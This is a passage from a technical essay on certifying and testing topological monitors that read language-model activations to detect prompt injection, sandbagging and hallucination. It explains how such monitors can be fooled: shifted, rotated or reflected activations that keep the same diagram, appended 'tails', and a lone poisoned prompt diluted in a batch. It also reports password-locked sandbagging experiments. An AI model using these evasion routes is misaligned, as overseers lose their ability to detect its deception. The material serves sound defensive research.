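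Real substitutions reach that limit, since Khatri's early-layer activations for different tokens differed by about their own length. Perpendicular activations of equal length differ by 1.41 times that length, and no certificate of this kind could cover a difference that large.

When a cloud consists of the activations of a prompt's tokens, where the attacker inserts text determines how the cloud changes. In a model that generates text, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Appending a sentence to the prompt therefore adds points to the cloud without moving the existing ones. Inserting a sentence at the beginning also adds points, but it can move all the original ones too.

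A company could avoid these bounds by running the model on every allowed variant of a flagged prompt, but it could then also run the monitor on each variant and see whether the flag remains, without needing the stability theorem. For a prompt of 500 tokens with ten substitutes each, this takes 5,000 runs to cover one substitution and about 12.5 million to cover two at once. The theorem would help only if bounding how far the activations move took less computation than trying the variants.

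### What one distant vector does to a diagram

Suppose a cloud has 500 activations, all within 0.1 of one another, so every finite bar in its diagram is at most 0.1 long. An attacker appends a token whose activation is 10 away from the nearest of them. The new point remains a separate component until the threshold reaches 10, which creates a bar from 0 to 10. No bar in the old diagram is close to this one, so it pairs with the diagonal, which is half the bar's length away. The bottleneck distance between the diagrams is therefore 5.

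The Hausdorff distance between the two clouds is 10, so the stability theorem allows a bottleneck distance of up to 20 between their persistence diagrams. The actual distance is well within that bound. But the monitor from the worked example has a certified bottleneck radius of only 0.4, so its certificate no longer guarantees the decision, even though 500 of the 501 activations have not moved.

Loops are also sensitive to a single added point, even in a large cloud, as the point at the centre of the unit square showed for a small one. If 1,000 points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, their loop lasts from a threshold of about 0.006 to about 1.73. Adding one point at the centre fills the loop at a threshold of 1, when that point joins all the others, and this removes about 42% of the bar's length. *Robust Persistence Diagrams using Reproducing Kernels* (Vishwanath, Kuriki and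 colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in a noisy circle, where a few outliers greatly shorten the main loop's bar and create several spurious loops.

Replacing a token has a similar effect when one activation moves a long way and the rest move little. A monitor that could tolerate a few large movements would therefore suit text better than one that tolerates many tiny ones.

### Diagrams that discount outliers

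One way to reduce the influence of outliers is to build the diagram from a function called the distance to a measure. Its value at any location in space is the square root of the average squared distance to the k nearest data points. The growing shape at threshold t contains every location where this value is at most t. With k = 1, the value is the distance to the nearest data point.

If the data points move, the value at any location changes by at most the root mean square of the k largest movements. When every point moves by ε, this limit is ε, so the usual protection against small movements remains. When only one point moves, by a distance D, the limit is D/√k. By the bottleneck theorem, the diagram changes by no more than this limit. A classifier with a certified bottleneck radius of 0.4 could therefore tolerate a single activation moving just under 0.4 with k = 1, and just under 4 with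 k = 100.

In the example of the cluster with one distant vector, thresholds correspond to ball radii, so the distant vector produces a bar from 0 to 5 when k = 1. When k = 10, it produces no bar. Nine of the ten data points nearest to it belong to the cluster, so the value falls steadily along the line from the distant vector to the cluster, and no separate region forms around the distant vector.

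An attacker can overcome this by adding more vectors. With six at the same distant spot, a bar of length 0.1 appears, and with ten the full bar from 0 to 5 returns. A larger k forces the attacker to add more vectors, but it also blurs small features that the monitor may need. Because D/√k grows with D, a single vector can still have a large effect if it is far enough away. Vishwanath and colleagues likewise note that the influence of one outlier on this kind of diagram is not guaranteed to be finite.

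Kernel-based diagrams limit the effect of distant points. The method places a smooth bump over each data point and averages the bumps to estimate the density of points around each location. The filtration starts with the densest regions and gradually adds sparser ones. If an attacker adds one point to a cloud of 1,000, the average changes by less than a thousandth of one bump's height, however far away the new point is. Replacing 5% of the points changes it by at most 5% of that height.

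This guarantee is useful only if many bumps overlap. If the activations are too far apart for their bumps to overlap, the density at each activation is itself only about a thousandth of a bump's height, and moving one activation can remove a whole component from the diagram.

Vishwanath and colleagues go further by giving outliers less weight. Their method estimates the density, reduces the weights of points that fit it poorly, and re-estimates the density, repeating until the estimate settles. They prove a bound on the rate at which the diagram changes when a vanishingly small share of the data moves to one location. For some versions of the method, this bound doesn't depend on how far away that location is. But because the bound describes only the rate of change at zero, it doesn't certify robustness against an attacker who controls 5% of the points.

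The method also needs most of the data to be genuine. Vishwanath and colleagues model the data as a mixture of signal and noise, with noise making up less than half. They drew points from two circles, added 20%, 30% or 40% as many random noise points, and repeated the test 100 times at each level. The reweighted diagrams were closer to those of the clean data than ordinary kernel diagrams were, especially at the higher noise levels. However, these experiments used random noise, which is a much easier test than points placed by an attacker.

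The share of the point cloud an attacker controls depends on the monitor and the attack. Someone who plants an eight-token instruction in a 500-token document writes 1.6% of the tokens, and an attacker who controls one prompt in a batch of 4,096 controls about 0.02% of the points. But a user trying to extract forbidden information writes the entire prompt, so there is no majority of genuine points for the method to rely on.

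Even when the attacker controls few points, ignoring outliers can help the attack. In the 500-token document, the outliers may be the activations that reveal the planted instruction. With k = 20, a distant group of eight such activations would not form a component, and the diagram could look much like that of a document without the instruction. A robust diagram makes sense when the evidence of wrongdoing is spread across most of the cloud and the attacker can disturb only a small part of it.

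Computation is also an obstacle. Vishwanath and colleagues evaluate their functions on a grid, which took about 77 seconds for 1,000 points in three dimensions at the finest resolution. In 4,096 dimensions, a grid with only ten steps per axis would have 10^4096 cells. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that weighted versions of the Vietoris-Rips filtration, developed by other researchers, might reduce the work. These filtrations need only the data points and the distances between them, so they could in principle handle activations.

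### Certificates counted in edits

A different approach counts the attacker's edits directly. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a method for certifying decisions within a chosen edit distance, using a form of randomised smoothing that only makes deletions. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies this method to text classification with any number of classes.

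The method makes many copies of a text, deletes each token in each copy with probability p, and classifies what remains. Suppose an attacker substitutes r tokens, and imagine deleting the same positions from the original and the altered text. With probability p^r, all the altered positions are among those deleted. The remaining texts are then identical and receive the same label. The share of copies flagged can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. Similar reasoning covers insertions and deletions, so if a share q of the original's copies are flagged, a majority is still flagged after any r edits as long as

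q − (1 − p^r) > 1/2.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.99, this allows six edits anywhere in the text. The guarantee doesn't depend on how far an edit moves an embedding or an activation, so it needs no Lipschitz constant for the model. Like other smoothing guarantees, it holds only with high probability.

*RS-Del* also allows the classes to have different decision thresholds, which suits a monitor whose designer cares more about missed attacks than about false alarms. If the monitor flags a text when at least 20% of its copies are flagged, the same text stays flagged after 14 edits instead of six. But more harmless texts will also cross the lower threshold.

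Certifying against larger attacks requires deleting more tokens. To cover a 20-token suffix under majority voting, p must be about 0.967, which leaves the classifier an average of 17 tokens from a 500-token prompt. The 20% threshold would leave about 38. A fixed deletion rate that leaves 50 tokens of a long prompt may leave only two of a short one, so *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the rate to the input.

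Edit distance is also a poor measure of change in meaning. Inserting "not" can turn a harmful instruction into a warning, and a monitor with the certificate must then treat both alike. An attacker can also reword a request completely, perhaps with 100 edits, without changing its meaning.

Smoothing requires extra runs of the language model, but they take less compute here because the copies are short. With p = 0.9, a thousand copies contain about as many tokens as 100 full prompts. This is still too much compute for all traffic but may be practical for a small number of suspicious cases. The classifier that labels each copy can be a linear probe or a topological monitor. If it is topological, the guarantee still comes entirely from the deletions and the vote, not from the stability theorem.

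How well this suits a monitor depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A request for help with a weapon may be recognisable from a tenth of its words, so a probe trained on such fragments could still detect it. Deception is harder to detect this way because it depends on what the model knows and what it has been asked to do. With most of the prompt missing, the model may no longer have a reason to lie, and its activations may carry little information about those it had when it deceived the user.

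## Can different activations have the same diagram?

Two different clouds can have the same diagram, and the stability theorem doesn't rule this out because it sets no minimum distance between their diagrams. If a harmful cloud and a harmless one have the same diagram, any monitor that uses only the diagram must make the same decision about both, so it either misses the harmful cloud or wrongly flags the harmless one. A better vectorisation, more training data or a wider margin can't help, because the classifier still receives the same input for both clouds.

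### Shifts, rotations and reflections

As an earlier example showed, rotating a cloud can remove a linear probe's flag without changing the diagram. *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (Oudot and Solomon, 2018) points out that translating a cloud also leaves its diagram unchanged. Reflecting a cloud preserves the diagram too, and can also remove a probe's flags. If every activation h becomes −h, a probe that flags activations whose first number is above zero passes everything it had flagged.

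Translations matter most in practice, because linear probes are very good at detecting them. Suppose deception's only effect is to add the same vector v to every activation. The cloud from a batch of deceptive prompts is then a shifted copy of the cloud from the matching honest prompts. If v is long compared with the spread of the activations along it, a linear probe easily separates the two batches, but their diagrams are identical for any v. Although real activations won't shift this uniformly, any shift common to the whole batch still contributes nothing to the diagram.

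Deception is easier to detect in a batch that mixes honest and deceptive prompts. If v is long, the two groups form separate clusters, which produce a long component bar. A designer could create such a mix by adding a fixed set of known honest activations to every cloud. The bar would then show roughly how far a batch had shifted, though not in which direction. But the monitor would depend on the model's coordinates.

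### Clouds with the same tree

Two clouds can also share a diagram when no rigid motion turns one into the other. Compare the points (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), which lie on a line, with (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), which form a corner. In each cloud two pairs of points are 1 apart, so all three points merge at threshold 1 and the component bars are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, ∞). The last edge appears at threshold 2 on the line and about 1.414 at the corner, but in both clouds it completes a triangle that fills at once, so neither has a loop. A probe that outputs the second coordinate gives one of the corner's points a score of 1 and every other point in both clouds a score of 0.

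These clouds belong to a family that Oudot and Solomon describe, in which the angle between the two short sides can be anything from 90 to 180 degrees. (For the Vietoris-Rips filtration alone, the angle can go down to 60 degrees.)

Component bars depend only on the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the network of smallest total length that connects all the points. One way to build the tree is to go through the pairs of points from closest to farthest, drawing an edge whenever it joins two separate pieces. Each edge drawn ends one component bar, so the finite deaths are the lengths of these edges. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (Beers, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) gives a full proof of this well-known fact. The component bars don't record which edges of the tree meet, or at what angle.

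Clouds with the same diagram can differ greatly. Suppose one cloud has 4,096 activations on a straight line, one unit apart. A second cloud has the same number of activations, also joined by steps of length 1, but each step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which is possible in 4,096 dimensions. The ends of the first cloud are 4,095 apart, and the ends of the second are only about 64 apart. Both clouds have 4,095 component bars from 0 to 1. Neither has a loop, because any edge that skips an intermediate point is the longest side of a triangle with that point, so the triangle fills as soon as the edge appears.

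*Generic families of finite metric spaces with identical or trivial 1-dimensional persistence* (Smith and Kurlin, 2024) calls a sequence of this kind a tail and proves that a tail with any number of points can be attached to an existing cloud without changing the cloud's loop diagram. The tail must start at a point v on the outside of the cloud and lead away from it in a cone narrow enough that the angle at v between any old point and any new one is at least 90 degrees. An edge between an old point and a new one is then the longest side of a triangle with v, so it can't open a loop. Small movements of the points usually preserve this arrangement.

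If the activations of text appended to a prompt formed a tail, a monitor that used only loops, like the classifiers tested on ORBIT5K, would give the same score however much text the attacker appended. Component bars would reveal the addition, since each new point adds a bar. But the theorem is about geometry and doesn't show that any text could make a model's activations form a tail.

Smith and Kurlin also measured loops in random clouds of up to 40 points in up to 10 dimensions. Most bars were short, and in the higher dimensions the longest ones rarely stood out once the clouds had more than a few points. If two unrelated clouds have only short loop bars, their loop diagrams are close together, because every bar can pair with the nearby diagonal.

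### How much of the cloud does a diagram fix?

The fibre of a diagram is the set of all clouds that have that diagram. Beers and colleagues study fibres using critical edges, which are edges whose length is a birth or death value in the diagram. They prove that a slight change to a generic cloud preserves its diagram exactly when the critical edges keep their lengths. Generic clouds are all clouds except special arrangements, such as a perfect square, which together have zero volume in the space of all clouds.

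For Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues used clouds of 4,096 activations with 4,096 numbers each. The points in a cloud of this size can move in 16,777,216 independent ways. Rotations and translations account for 8,390,656 of these. The other 8,386,560 change the cloud's shape, one for each pair of points, because in this many dimensions each distance can vary slightly while all the others stay fixed. A diagram with 4,095 finite component bars and 2,000 loops fixes at most 8,095 of these distances, fewer than one in a thousand.

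The diagram never records the longest distance. The last edge joins two points that are already connected to every other point, and the shape has no holes left by then, so adding the edge doesn't change the diagram. A generic cloud with at most one more point than it has dimensions can therefore always change shape without changing its diagram, even if the diagram includes higher-dimensional holes. Beers and colleagues work through the case of three points, and the same reasoning covers the larger clouds.

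They also bound the dimension of the whole fibre. For n points in d dimensions, it is at most nd − n + 1. If the cloud is generic and its diagram has k distinct finite birth and death values, including zero, the fibre's dimension is at least nd − k + 1.

With more points, a diagram can sometimes determine the cloud's shape. The critical edges act like rigid rods joined by hinges. If a generic cloud has at least d + 2 points and the rods permit only one shape, then every cloud with the same diagram is a rotated, reflected or translated copy. If the rods cannot flex, even if they could be reassembled into another shape, then we know only that no slightly different shape has the same diagram. This is true of a slightly irregular square, for example, because its four sides and shorter diagonal are critical and hold it rigid.

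Rigidity requires many rods in high dimensions. For 10,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, at least 32.6 million edges, or about 65% of all pairs, would have to be critical. In *Fibers of point cloud persistence*, a talk on the same results, Theran (2026) lists as an open question whether a diagram can determine a generic cloud whose rods permit more than one shape.

Discarding information is not a fault in itself. A linear probe does it too, reducing each activation of 4,096 numbers to a single score. But training chooses which direction the probe keeps, whereas the filtration fixes what a persistence diagram discards before training begins. These counts also measure only how much room an attacker has in principle. To use that room, the attacker needs a text that still does the harm and whose activations have the same diagram as a cloud from harmless text.

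### When robustness becomes a blind spot

Image classifiers have a similar problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that deep networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and too invariant to changes that do. They attribute the excessive invariance partly to cross-entropy, the standard training objective. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs), they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. A monitor that reads only those activations, whether linear or topological, could not detect such a change.

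Training for robustness can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable to changes of this kind than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to classifiers with certificates. The attack made small changes that altered an image's class according to human labellers, but the classifier kept its old answer, as its certificate guaranteed, and was therefore wrong.

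Tramèr and colleagues also prove that excessive invariance can arise from overly robust features in the data. Such a feature predicts the label well on the available examples but stays the same under changes large enough to alter the true label. Suppose every deceptive batch in a monitor's training data has a long loop and no honest batch does. The monitor can then separate them perfectly, with wide margins, by checking only for the loop. If a new deceptive batch is a shifted copy of an honest one, the monitor passes it with the same wide margin as the original.

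The image attacks stayed within a small radius, but a topological monitor is invariant to translations of any length, whatever its training data. The image experiments show that a larger certified radius is not always better, since some inputs within it may need a different decision. They don't show that real deception falls into the monitor's blind spot for translations.

### Can a richer summary recover the difference?

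One repair is to keep bars of length zero. In the three-point clouds, the last edge creates a loop that the triangle fills at the same threshold, giving a bar (2, 2) for the line and (1.414, 1.414) for the corner. Ordinary diagrams drop these bars. *Ephemeral persistence features and the stability of filtered chain complexes* studies a "verbose barcode" that keeps them, proves that it is stable under suitable distances, and gives examples of clouds that it distinguishes but ordinary diagrams don't. The verbose barcode still depends only on the distances between points, so it can't detect a shift common to all the points.

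*Persistent Homology Transform for Modeling Shapes and Surfaces* (2013) introduced the persistent homology transform for solid shapes and surfaces. For each direction, a flat sheet sweeps through the shape at right angles to that direction. The part of the shape behind the sheet grows as the sheet advances, and this gives one persistence diagram. The transform is the collection of these diagrams for all directions. The 2013 paper proves that in three dimensions no two shapes of the kind it considers have the same transform, and Oudot and Solomon describe later proofs for every dimension.

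A finite cloud of activations has no edges between its points, so each activation h starts a component when the sheet reaches height v·h, and the component never dies. The diagram for direction v is therefore a list of the values v·h, which are the scores of a linear probe with weights v and b = 0. The full transform contains the scores of every such probe. It separates the line from the corner because, in the direction (0,1), the line's scores are 0, 0, 0 and the corner's are 0, 0, 1.

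These scores are as stable as those of any linear probe, and Skraba and Turner prove stability results for transforms of more general shapes. But rotating the activations changes the diagram in each fixed direction, so the transform is not independent of the coordinate system. That independence is one of the main reasons to prefer topology to a probe.

A monitor can't examine infinitely many directions either. *How Many Directions Determine a Shape and other Sufficiency Results* (2018) proves that finitely many are enough for a shape built from simplices, if the shape is not too flat around any corner. The number depends on the shape's geometry as well as its dimension. In the bound that Oudot and Solomon quote, one term is raised to the power 2d, where d is the dimension, so the exponent is 8,192 for activations of 4,096 numbers. Even if a summary determined the whole cloud, the classifier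 would still have to find the harmful difference.

A simpler option is to run one linear probe beside the topological monitor and flag any input that either of them flags. The probe can detect a shift that the diagram misses, but adding it produces more false alarms. If both flag an input, it stays flagged as long as the activations move no further than the larger of the two certified radii.

### Lower bounds begin at the diagram

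The landmark vectorisations described earlier offer another reply, because they come with a lower bound on the distance between vectors. For diagrams A and B with vectors Φ(A) and Φ(B), the bound that Majhi and colleagues use has the form

distance between Φ(A) and Φ(B) ≥ λ × (bottleneck distance between A and B − R₁),

where λ is a positive constant and R₁ is a fixed scale of the landmark grid. Diagrams that are more than R₁ apart must therefore get different vectors, provided the contributions of their bars don't cancel. An earlier construction by Mitra and Virk needs no such condition because it gives every combination of landmarks its own coordinate. With 100 landmarks and 50 bars, that would take 100^50, or 10^100, coordinates at each scale.

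Neither version of the bound can separate the line from the corner, because their diagrams are identical. The bottleneck distance is therefore zero and the right-hand side is negative. The bound applies to the step from the diagram to the vector, but the difference between the clouds is lost earlier, in the step from the activations to the diagram. No similar lower bound can exist for that earlier step. It would have to give a positive distance between the diagrams of any two clouds with different shapes, and the line and the corner have different shapes but identical diagrams.

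Majhi and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem on NCI1 and NCI109, two benchmarks of molecules represented as graphs. The classes differ in their discrete node labels, which the functions used to build the diagrams don't take into account. The researchers call this "descriptor blindness" and attribute the method's weak results on those benchmarks to the choice of functions, not the embedding.

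A designer can test for such insensitivity before training a classifier. *Pull-back Geometry of Persistent Homology Encodings* (Liang, Turkeš and colleagues, 2023) calculates how fast a persistence image changes when the points of a cloud move in a chosen way. If the rate is close to zero, that movement barely affects the image. In the paper's experiments, this rate correlated with how well the images worked for a classification task.

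For an activation monitor, the movement to test would be the one from honest activations towards deceptive ones. Any part of that movement that shifts all the activations equally contributes zero, so the result depends only on how deception changes the distances between them.

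## How have topological detectors fared in tests and under attack?

Topological detectors do well at recognising attacks that resemble their training data, and some have coped with attacks designed to fool a different system. Neither result shows that a detector can withstand an attacker who targets the detector itself. Few experiments have tested this, and those used images and hand-edited diagrams rather than language models.

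### Perfect accuracy on groups of prompts

Fay and colleagues presented the most extensive test on language models at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. It covered six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: two versions of Phi-3, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The main data came from TaskTracker, a collection of more than 62,000 examples that each combine a user's request with a retrieved block of text. In the "poisoned" examples, the block contains an injected instruction taken from standard collections of harmful requests.

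Fay and colleagues drew 64 groups of 4,096 clean activations and 64 groups of 4,096 poisoned ones from each of five layers, and computed a Vietoris-Rips persistence diagram for every group. They summarised each diagram with 41 numbers, then removed those that correlated with one another, which left between four and nine per layer for Mistral 7B. A logistic regression trained on 70% of the groups classified all the remaining groups correctly, at every layer they examined in all six models.

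Each test item was a group of thousands of prompts, either all clean or all poisoned. With groups this large, a tiny difference between the classes is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose a score averages 0.1 higher for poisoned prompts than for clean ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A threshold halfway between the two averages classifies only 52% of single prompts correctly. The mean of 4,096 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/64, so the same threshold applied to group means classifies more than 99.9% of groups correctly.

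The statistics of a diagram also become steadier as groups of prompts grow, although they are not simple averages over prompts. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, larger groups from the same class had more similar summaries, and the gap between the classes widened with group size. At the later layers, groups of 100 prompts were enough for perfect classification.

The test set was also small, with about 38 groups per layer, and it overlapped with the training set. Each class had 64 groups of 4,096 examples, or 262,144 draws, but the collection held only about 62,000 examples across both classes. Each example therefore appears in more than four groups on average, and nearly every prompt in a test group also appears in some training group. The perfect score shows that these two collections of prompts have different diagrams, but not that the classifier would recognise attacks from a new source.

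### Linear probes on the same data

For comparison, Fay and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral 7B. The classifiers differ in how they choose the flat boundary between clean and poisoned activations. The table shows their accuracy on held-out data.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis, single prompts | Linear support vector machine, single prompts | Logistic regression, single prompts | Topological classifier, groups of 4,096 |
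|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

From layer 16 onwards, every linear method classified every prompt correctly on its own, which is harder than classifying a group. The topological classifier had a clear advantage only at layer 1, over two of the three linear methods, and it used 4,096 activations instead of one. A fair comparison would give the linear classifiers the mean of a whole group. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the classes well, and they present their method mainly as a way to describe how the two sets of activations differ, not as a better detector.

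A monitor in use would also face groups that mix clean and poisoned prompts, which this experiment did not include. Suppose clean groups have a mean component death of 50 and poisoned groups have one of 55. An attacker sends one poisoned prompt in a batch of otherwise clean ones, and its activation is 100 away from its nearest neighbour. The new bar of length 100 raises the mean by about 0.01, roughly a four-hundredth of the gap between the classes, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise the prompt.

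Computing one diagram took about 37 seconds on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor. Spread over 4,096 prompts, that is about 9 milliseconds each, which might be acceptable. But the result flags the whole batch, so someone still has to find the prompt responsible. Recomputing the diagram with one prompt removed takes another 37 seconds, so testing every prompt this way would take about 42 hours on one processor.

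### What the diagrams picked up

In the poisoned groups, components generally merged at larger thresholds, and loops were fewer, formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression". In the last layer of Mistral 7B, poisoned groups had on average 166 fewer loops than clean ones, compared with only about four fewer in the first layer.

The pattern had exceptions. In the last layer of the smallest Phi-3 model, poisoned groups had 136 more loops than clean ones. In the last layer of Mixtral, the loops in poisoned groups were shorter-lived instead of longer-lived. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, poisoned groups had more loops than clean ones in some layers and fewer in others.

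The most informative statistic at every layer of Mistral 7B was the mean death of the components, which is the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree. It measures how spread out the activations are, not whether they form loops. Fay and colleagues caution against concluding that loops don't matter, since the statistics of loops and components correlate strongly. But if the two carry much the same information, a plain measure of distance might work as well as a persistence diagram. The paper's measurements of the angles between activation differences also suggest this, since poisoned examples were usually more spread out in the deeper layers.

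The extra spread may come from the variety of the inserted text, whether or not that text is harmful. Each poisoned example contains an additional instruction, and these instructions cover many subjects. Inserting harmless instructions of similar length into the clean examples would show how much of the difference remains.

Fay and colleagues also examined whether activations differ depending on whether the model obeyed the injected instruction. They used a different measure, which compares how far neighbouring activations spread in their main direction with how far they spread in all the others. In the middle layers, instructions that the model executed or ignored produced more even spread than clean prompts did, while those it refused produced less even spread. The measure could therefore help identify refusals, but it is of little use for distinguishing successful attacks from ones the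 model ignored.

### A signature that changes sign

The second set of experiments concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Every question appeared twice in training, once with a password and the correct answer, and once without the password and with a wrong answer. The fine-tuned models are "locked" when the password is absent and "unlocked" when it is present. (With fewer than 4,096 questions, the groups must have been smaller than before or have included repeats.)

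The next table shows how much later loops appeared, on average, in the adversarial condition ("poisoned" for prompt injection, "locked" for sandbagging). A negative number means loops appeared earlier.

| Layer | Mistral, injection | Mistral, sandbagging | Llama 3 8B, injection | Llama 3 8B, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
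| 16 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.57 | −0.67 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 14.7 | −14.6 | 18.3 | 0.98 |

In Llama 3 8B, both attacks made loops appear later. In Mistral, sandbagging made them appear earlier from layer 16 onwards, and by the last layer the shifts under the two attacks were almost equal in size and opposite in direction. The effect on the mean death of components also changed direction between Mistral's first layer and its later ones. Logistic regression still separated locked from unlocked groups perfectly in Mistral because Fay and colleagues trained a new classifier for each attack and layer.

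A company that wants to catch an unfamiliar attack has no examples of it to train on. If its monitor had learned from prompt injection to treat late loops as a sign of an attack, its verdicts from the last layer of the sandbagging Mistral would be reversed.

The number of loops was more consistent. The locked condition had fewer loops in nine of the ten comparisons across the two models, and the tenth showed almost no difference. But the stability theorem gives no guarantee for the number of loops. The mean death of the components can have a guarantee, but the difference in mean death between conditions changed sign.

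In the sandbagging test, the classifier may have detected the effect of the password's text on later activations instead of the decision to underperform, because every unlocked prompt contains the password and no locked prompt does. Comparing locked prompts with prompts that contain an equally long but incorrect password would help show which one it detected.

Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, also studied sandbagging, along with code-injection attacks. They found that adversarial inputs changed both loops and voids (hollow spaces, the equivalent of loops one dimension up) in the attention maps of smaller models such as BERT and RoBERTa. This is further evidence that attacks can leave a topological trace, but a trace in attention maps is a different signal from one in a cloud of activations.

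### Detectors that read one input at a time

Fay and colleagues also built a point cloud from a single prompt, using its last token's activations at two layers. They plotted each of the 4,096 positions in the vector as a point, with its value at one layer as the horizontal coordinate and its value at the other as the vertical one. If every value were the same at both layers, all the points would lie on a diagonal line, so loops indicate that some values changed between the layers. In Mistral, clean prompts had a greater total length of loop bars than poisoned ones in the early layers, but the order reversed at around layer 12. It never reversed in the small Phi-3 model.

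This cloud lies in a plane, where Skraba and Turner's constant for loops is at most 18. If one of the two activations moves by a distance r, the 4,096 points move by at most √4,096 × r, or 64r, in total. The total length of the loop bars changes by at most 18 × 64r, or 1,152r. This bound is still loose, but it is thousands of times smaller than the general bound for 4,096 points in a high-dimensional space. The drawback is that the cloud depends on the model's coordinates. Fay and colleagues report averages over 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts, so it is unclear how often this summary would classify a single prompt correctly.

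Other researchers have built detectors for single answers, mostly to find hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) averages the attention weights over all the heads in a layer and joins two tokens by an edge if the weight between them is among the largest. This gives one graph per layer, all with the same tokens as vertices.

Edges both appear and disappear from one layer to the next, so HalluZig uses zigzag persistence, which allows for both. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it inserts a graph with the edges of both between their two graphs. A loop's bar then runs from the layer where the loop appears to the layer where it vanishes. The detector summarises the resulting diagram, for example as a persistence image, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classifies the summary.

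On a set of passages that people had checked for errors, HalluZig ranked a hallucinated passage above a sound one 82% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best competing method, which also uses attention, did so 68% to 72% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of sound passages, HalluZig caught 27% to 46% of the hallucinated ones. On a second data set, made up of summaries, it ranked pairs correctly 73% to 74% of the time and caught 18% to 26% of hallucinations at the same false-alarm rate. These are the best results from several random seeds, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. The comparisons did not include a linear probe trained on activations.

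HalluZig did better when it tracked loops across layers than when it computed a separate diagram for each layer. A classifier trained on one model's diagrams also worked on another model without retraining, beating the attention baseline by 3% in one direction of transfer and 7% in the other. Samaga and colleagues suggest that different models may share a pattern of hallucination.

HalluZig uses persistence, but the stability theorems for point clouds are of little help to it. Suppose a loop lasts from layer 3 to layer 20, and one of its edges has an attention weight just above the cutoff at layer 10. A tiny change can remove that edge at layer 10 alone. The loop then vanishes there and returns in the next graph, so its long bar splits into two shorter ones.

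Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, describe their detector as topological too, but it doesn't use persistent homology. It starts from Forman-Ricci curvature, which is low for an edge when much of a graph's information has to pass through that edge. Computing the full curvature is slow for long texts, so the detector uses simpler substitutes that measure how much attention pairs of tokens give to others and how evenly each attention head spreads its weight. A linear probe combines the results.

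Across 16 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature, this detector's ranking score ranged from 73.5% to 85.3%. It scored below at least one of two baselines in three of the 16 combinations. GPT-4 labelled the answers. In a manual check of 100 prompts, 87% to 92% of its labels were correct, depending on the model, so some of the detector's apparent errors may be labelling errors.

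The signature of hallucination again varied by model. When Llama and Mistral models hallucinated, their attention spread more widely, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B many tokens attended more to themselves. Jalilifard and colleagues attribute both patterns to impaired sharing of context, but a detector that always treated the same direction of change as suspicious would fail on some of the models.

### Attacks designed for another target

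A detector may catch attacks that defeated a different defence simply because the attackers never tried to evade the detector. Fay and colleagues tested their signature on LLMail-Inject, a data set from a public competition in which people tried to get prompt injections past four defences, separately and combined. One defence, TaskTracker, reads activations, and some entries were designed to evade it. No defence in the competition used persistence diagrams, so the entrants had no reason to alter the topological features.

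The competition data had no matching clean examples, so the researchers generated 100 with a language model and checked them by hand. They then compared the two sets at layer 16 of Mistral 7B:

| Statistic | Clean | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of component bars | 64 | 50 |
| Median component death | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mean component death | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| Number of loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median birth of loops | 69.4 | 84.9 |

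Fay and colleagues conclude that the signature persists under these attacks, citing fewer loops, later loop births and a higher median death. However, the attack diagram also has fewer component bars, which suggests that its cloud had fewer distinct points, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops whatever their shape.

The mean death of the components fell, although in the main experiment a higher mean was the best sign of poisoning. Fay and colleagues attribute the fall to a small subset of the attack activations that merged at very low thresholds. Perhaps some entrants submitted several near-identical versions of one attack. Whatever the cause, near-copies lowered the mean unintentionally, as in the earlier example of the square with an extra point. A monitor that relied on the mean would have scored these attacks as less suspicious than the clean examples. The test compared statistics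 and didn't measure how accurately a trained topological classifier would have classified the attacks.

Perez and Reinauer ran an earlier test of the same kind in *The Topological BERT* (2022). They turned each of the 144 attention heads in the 2018 language model BERT into a graph. The vertices were tokens, and stronger attention between two tokens made the edge between them shorter. Each graph yielded one persistence image for its components and one for its loops, and a neural network classified each sentence from its 288 images. On four standard tasks, including spam detection and film-review sentiment, the best versions of this classifier came close to BERT's accuracy or slightly exceeded it.

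The researchers used the program TextAttack to alter film reviews until BERT's classification changed, which produced 89 successful attacks. The topological classifier's output stayed the same on 46 of them (52%). This is surprising at first, because the classifier's input is the attention of the same BERT model that the attacks fooled.

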